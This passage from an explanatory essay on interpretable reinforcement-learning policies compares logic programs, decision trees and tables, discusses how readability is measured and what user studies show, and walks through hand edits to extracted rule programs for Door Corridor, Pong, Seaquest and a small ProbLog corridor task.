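| 16 | row 0, column 0 | in the taxi | row 0, column 0 |
| 97 | row 0, column 4 | in the taxi | row 0, column 4 |
| 123 | row 1, column 1 | waiting at row 0, column 0 | row 4, column 3 |
| 136 | row 1, column 1 | in the taxi | row 0, column 0 |
| 479 | row 4, column 3 | in the taxi | row 4, column 3 |

In states 16, 97 and 479, the taxi is at the hotel with the passenger, so the agent should drop the passenger off. This fits the one printed disjunction that drops the passenger off with probability 1.000, which requires `conj_5` to be false. But the rule leaves out the fourth such state, 418, and includes two states where dropping off is illegal. The other conditions, more than 50 in each disjunction, have to make up for this.

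With atoms for the facts behind the number, the whole idea would take one line:

```
action(dropoff) :- in_taxi, at_hotel.
```

Even without better atoms, a table would be clearer than the extracted program. There are five possibilities for the passenger and four for the hotel, so 20 maps of the 5×5 grid, with the most probable action in each cell, would cover all 500 states. Rules are better when a few meaningful facts determine the action across a very large number of observations, as in Door Corridor. A tree works well when the inputs are ordered numbers, and a table when the situations are few enough to list.

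### Measuring readability by computer

Researchers often measure a policy's readability by its size, such as the number of rules or tree nodes. Size does not measure how much of the policy a reader needs to follow one decision. A balanced tree with 201 leaves is large, but each decision takes at most eight tests.

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton used the word simulatability for a person's ability to work through a model by hand. It can refer to how hard it is to calculate one output or how hard it is to read the whole model. The blackjack program isn't obviously easier to read in full than the MLP, because its disjunctions contain 7,437 conditions, while the MLP has 3,010 weights and biases. But calculating a single decision takes only true-or-false checks with the program, while the MLP requires 64 tanh values.

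Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, measured both kinds of simulatability without human readers, using the time a computer takes to choose one action and the size of the policy in bytes. They took networks that other researchers had already trained on 16 tasks, including pole balancing, simulated robots and Atari games, and trained about 40,000 simpler policies to imitate them. The simpler policies were linear formulas, ordinary decision trees, trees that test weighted sums, and small MLPs.

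Times and file sizes also depend on the software, as ProbLog's slow solver shows. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfolded" every policy into plain Python that carries out one operation after another. For MountainCar, where a car has to get out of a valley, an unfolded linear policy calculates three scores from the car's position x and velocity v:

$$\begin{aligned}
y_0 &= 0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575,\\
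y_1 &= -0.205x + 22.592v - 0.63,\\
y_2 &= -0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054.
\end{aligned}$$

The agent takes the action with the highest score. At x = −0.5 and v = 0, the scores are 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44, so it takes the third action and accelerates to the right. A reader can do this calculation in a minute, but it gives little idea of why the policy works.

Unfolding changed the measurements greatly. Before unfolding, policies of the same type had almost the same values regardless of size, which contradicts earlier user studies. After unfolding, trees were faster than MLPs, but an MLP could take up less space than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The ranking of the two types therefore depends on which kind of simulatability matters.

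The study also compared readability with reward, and no type of policy gave the best combination in every environment. An MLP did best on LunarLander and a tree did best on Pong, where policies had to be fairly simple to solve the game. None of the simpler policies solved Seaquest, which has 180 observed values. The number of observed values was the most useful feature for predicting how long a good policy takes to choose an action, accounting for about 81% of the total importance in a statistical model.

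Kohler and colleagues also timed formal checks on the MLPs. Each check tested whether the policy could choose certain actions within a range of states, for example whether a lander near the ground could push itself downwards. They generated 500 random checks per task and kept those where the policy could not choose the actions. Checking time increased roughly exponentially as the MLPs became more complex. They didn't time checks on the trees because these need different software, so the result doesn't show which type is faster to check.

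They argue that their measures are sound because the measures lead to conclusions similar to those of user studies. This is encouraging, but the measures capture only effort. For example, replacing `a_2` with `top_right_corner_wall` makes a program easier to understand, even though it also makes the program longer in bytes. The study also included no logic programs, so applying its results to them takes some guesswork. A reader follows a single path through a tree, but may have to check every rule of a logic program.

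### User studies

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by an overlapping team, did compare logical policies with other kinds. In it, 19 machine-learning practitioners judged four kinds of policy for Pong. They rated how well they could see which inputs mattered, how the policy used them, and whether the agent acted for the right reasons. The researchers' own tree programs got the highest ratings on all three, and NUDGE's weighted first-order rules came second.

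This is weak evidence about logic programs in general, because it covers one game and records the opinions of readers who already know the field. Participants can feel sure they understand a policy and still predict its actions wrongly, especially with NUDGE, where the weights matter as much as the rules.

*Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) comes closer to testing understanding. Participants read logic programs describing how a robot makes decisions, then chose between two angles. They could also say they didn't know. Their accuracy was above the 50% expected from guessing, and it was higher where they found the program helpful. The paper describes this as a minimal experiment and calls for more rigorous studies.

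In two more recent papers, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) and *ReShap* (2026), participants see states from Atari games with a readable policy and work out by hand which action the agent would take, a task with a definite right answer. In a second task, they watch clips of the original and the readable policy and rate how much they trust each agent. These ratings don't measure whether participants can read the policy, since a person can trust an agent that plays well without reading any of its rules.

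Baugh and colleagues report no user study. The prediction task would suit their programs well because it could show how long a program can get before people start to make mistakes, and whether a table of the same blackjack policy is easier to use.

### Editing the Door Corridor program

What Baugh and colleagues did test is whether a person can adapt a program to a new task. They created two variants of Door Corridor that differ from the original only in how the episode ends:

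| Task | What ends the episode | End of the shortest route | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Corridor | moving onto the goal | forward, forward | 8 |
| Door Corridor-T | toggling the goal from the cell in front of it | forward, toggle | 8 |
| Door Corridor-OT | toggling while standing on the goal | forward, forward, toggle | 9 |

An MLP trained on the original task never finished either variant within the step limit. Baugh and colleagues then edited the three-rule program by hand. For Door Corridor-T, they kept the existing rules for turning right and toggling, changed the "forward" rule and added a second rule for "toggle":

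```
action(forward) :- not a_1, a_2.
action(toggle) :- a_1, not a_3, a_12.
```

When the agent is in front of the goal, `a_1` has to be true so that the agent stops walking and toggles. The "forward" rule requires `a_1` to be false and the new "toggle" rule requires it to be true, so the two can never apply together.

For Door Corridor-OT, they kept the original rules for moving forward and toggling, added a condition for turning right, and wrote a different extra rule:

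```
action(turn_right) :- a_5, a_8, a_11.
action(toggle) :- not a_2, not a_3, not a_11.
```

The definitions of the invented predicates help explain the change to the "turn right" rule. If the goal is next to the corridor's end wall, an agent standing on the goal is not in a doorway, has no closed door ahead and can't see two cells ahead. Both `a_5` and `a_8` are then true, as they are at the start, so the original rule would make the agent turn right. The editor needed a predicate that distinguishes the two situations, and `a_11` is true at the start but false on the goal.

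The condition `not a_3` in the last rule of each program is redundant. If `a_3` is true, the agent toggles anyway, so deleting the condition would not change what the agent does.

Baugh and colleagues translated the edited rules back into network weights, attached the original encoder, and ran the resulting network without retraining. The agent finished both variants in the fewest possible steps.

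### What the editor had to know

The person editing the rules had to know how the task had changed and when the agent should act differently, and needed features that identify that point. The original program doesn't use `a_1`, `a_11` or `a_12`, and Baugh and colleagues print no definitions for them, so reading the three rules wasn't enough. The editor had to find out which of the encoder's 16 outputs were true at each step of the route.

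The encoder's outputs distinguished the goal from an open door partly by luck. The actor did not need this distinction in the original task, because the agent walks onto the goal just as it walks through an open door. But the distinction helps the critic, which shares the encoder, predict how many steps remain. Without such outputs, no edit to the rules could have solved the new task, and someone would have had to retrain the encoder or write a new feature by hand.

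The MLP's failure is weak evidence of how well networks adapt, because nobody edited or retrained the MLP, and the original program would also have failed on both variants. Baugh and colleagues don't report how long an MLP would take to learn the new endings.

A programmer could also change the MLP's behaviour more simply, by putting an override in front of the network. The raw observation encodes the goal as 5, so the override could toggle when the cell ahead contains that code and otherwise take the action the network chooses. This would probably solve Door Corridor-T without anyone reading the policy.

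One edit in the 2024 study by Kohler and colleagues is an override of this kind. In the Atari game Seaquest, the agent is supposed to rescue divers, but the score rewards it for killing enemies. The researchers edited a tree program by adding a first line that sends the agent up whenever it has collected a diver. With this line, which would also work in front of a neural network, the share of games in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

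The researchers' edit to the Pong program required a readable policy. One of the program's six tests used the vertical position of the enemy's paddle instead of the ball's. The two positions are 99.9% correlated in normal play, so the mistake doesn't affect the score there, but the program plays worse if the enemy stops moving after it returns the ball. The researchers replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y`. The program then played as well as before in the normal game and no longer got worse against the motionless enemy. Someone with only the network would have had to discover this dependence by experiment and could not have removed it by changing one name.

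### Editing probabilities

People can edit ProbLog programs too. In the four-cell corridor with wall sensors, the extracted program moves the agent right with a probability of 0.959 at the left wall and 0.419 elsewhere. Changing these numbers to 1 and 0.5 gives the best memoryless policy and shortens the average route from 9.33 steps to 9.

The edited program runs in ProbLog, but it can be translated back into network weights rule by rule only if it is a true-or-false program. A network with the same AND nodes may not be able to produce the probabilities the editor wants.

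Suppose the new network has a single AND node, which is true when there is a wall on the left. An OR node with only one weight has no bias, so changing the AND node from true to false reverses the sign of the gap between the raw outputs for "right" and "left" but not its size. If the agent goes right with probability p at the wall, it must therefore go right with probability 1 − p elsewhere. No choice of weights comes close to giving probabilities of 1 and 0.5. The editor would have to add AND nodes and fit the OR weights to the new probabilities, which amounts to retraining part of the network. For a task with only two observations, copying the probabilities into a table is much easier.
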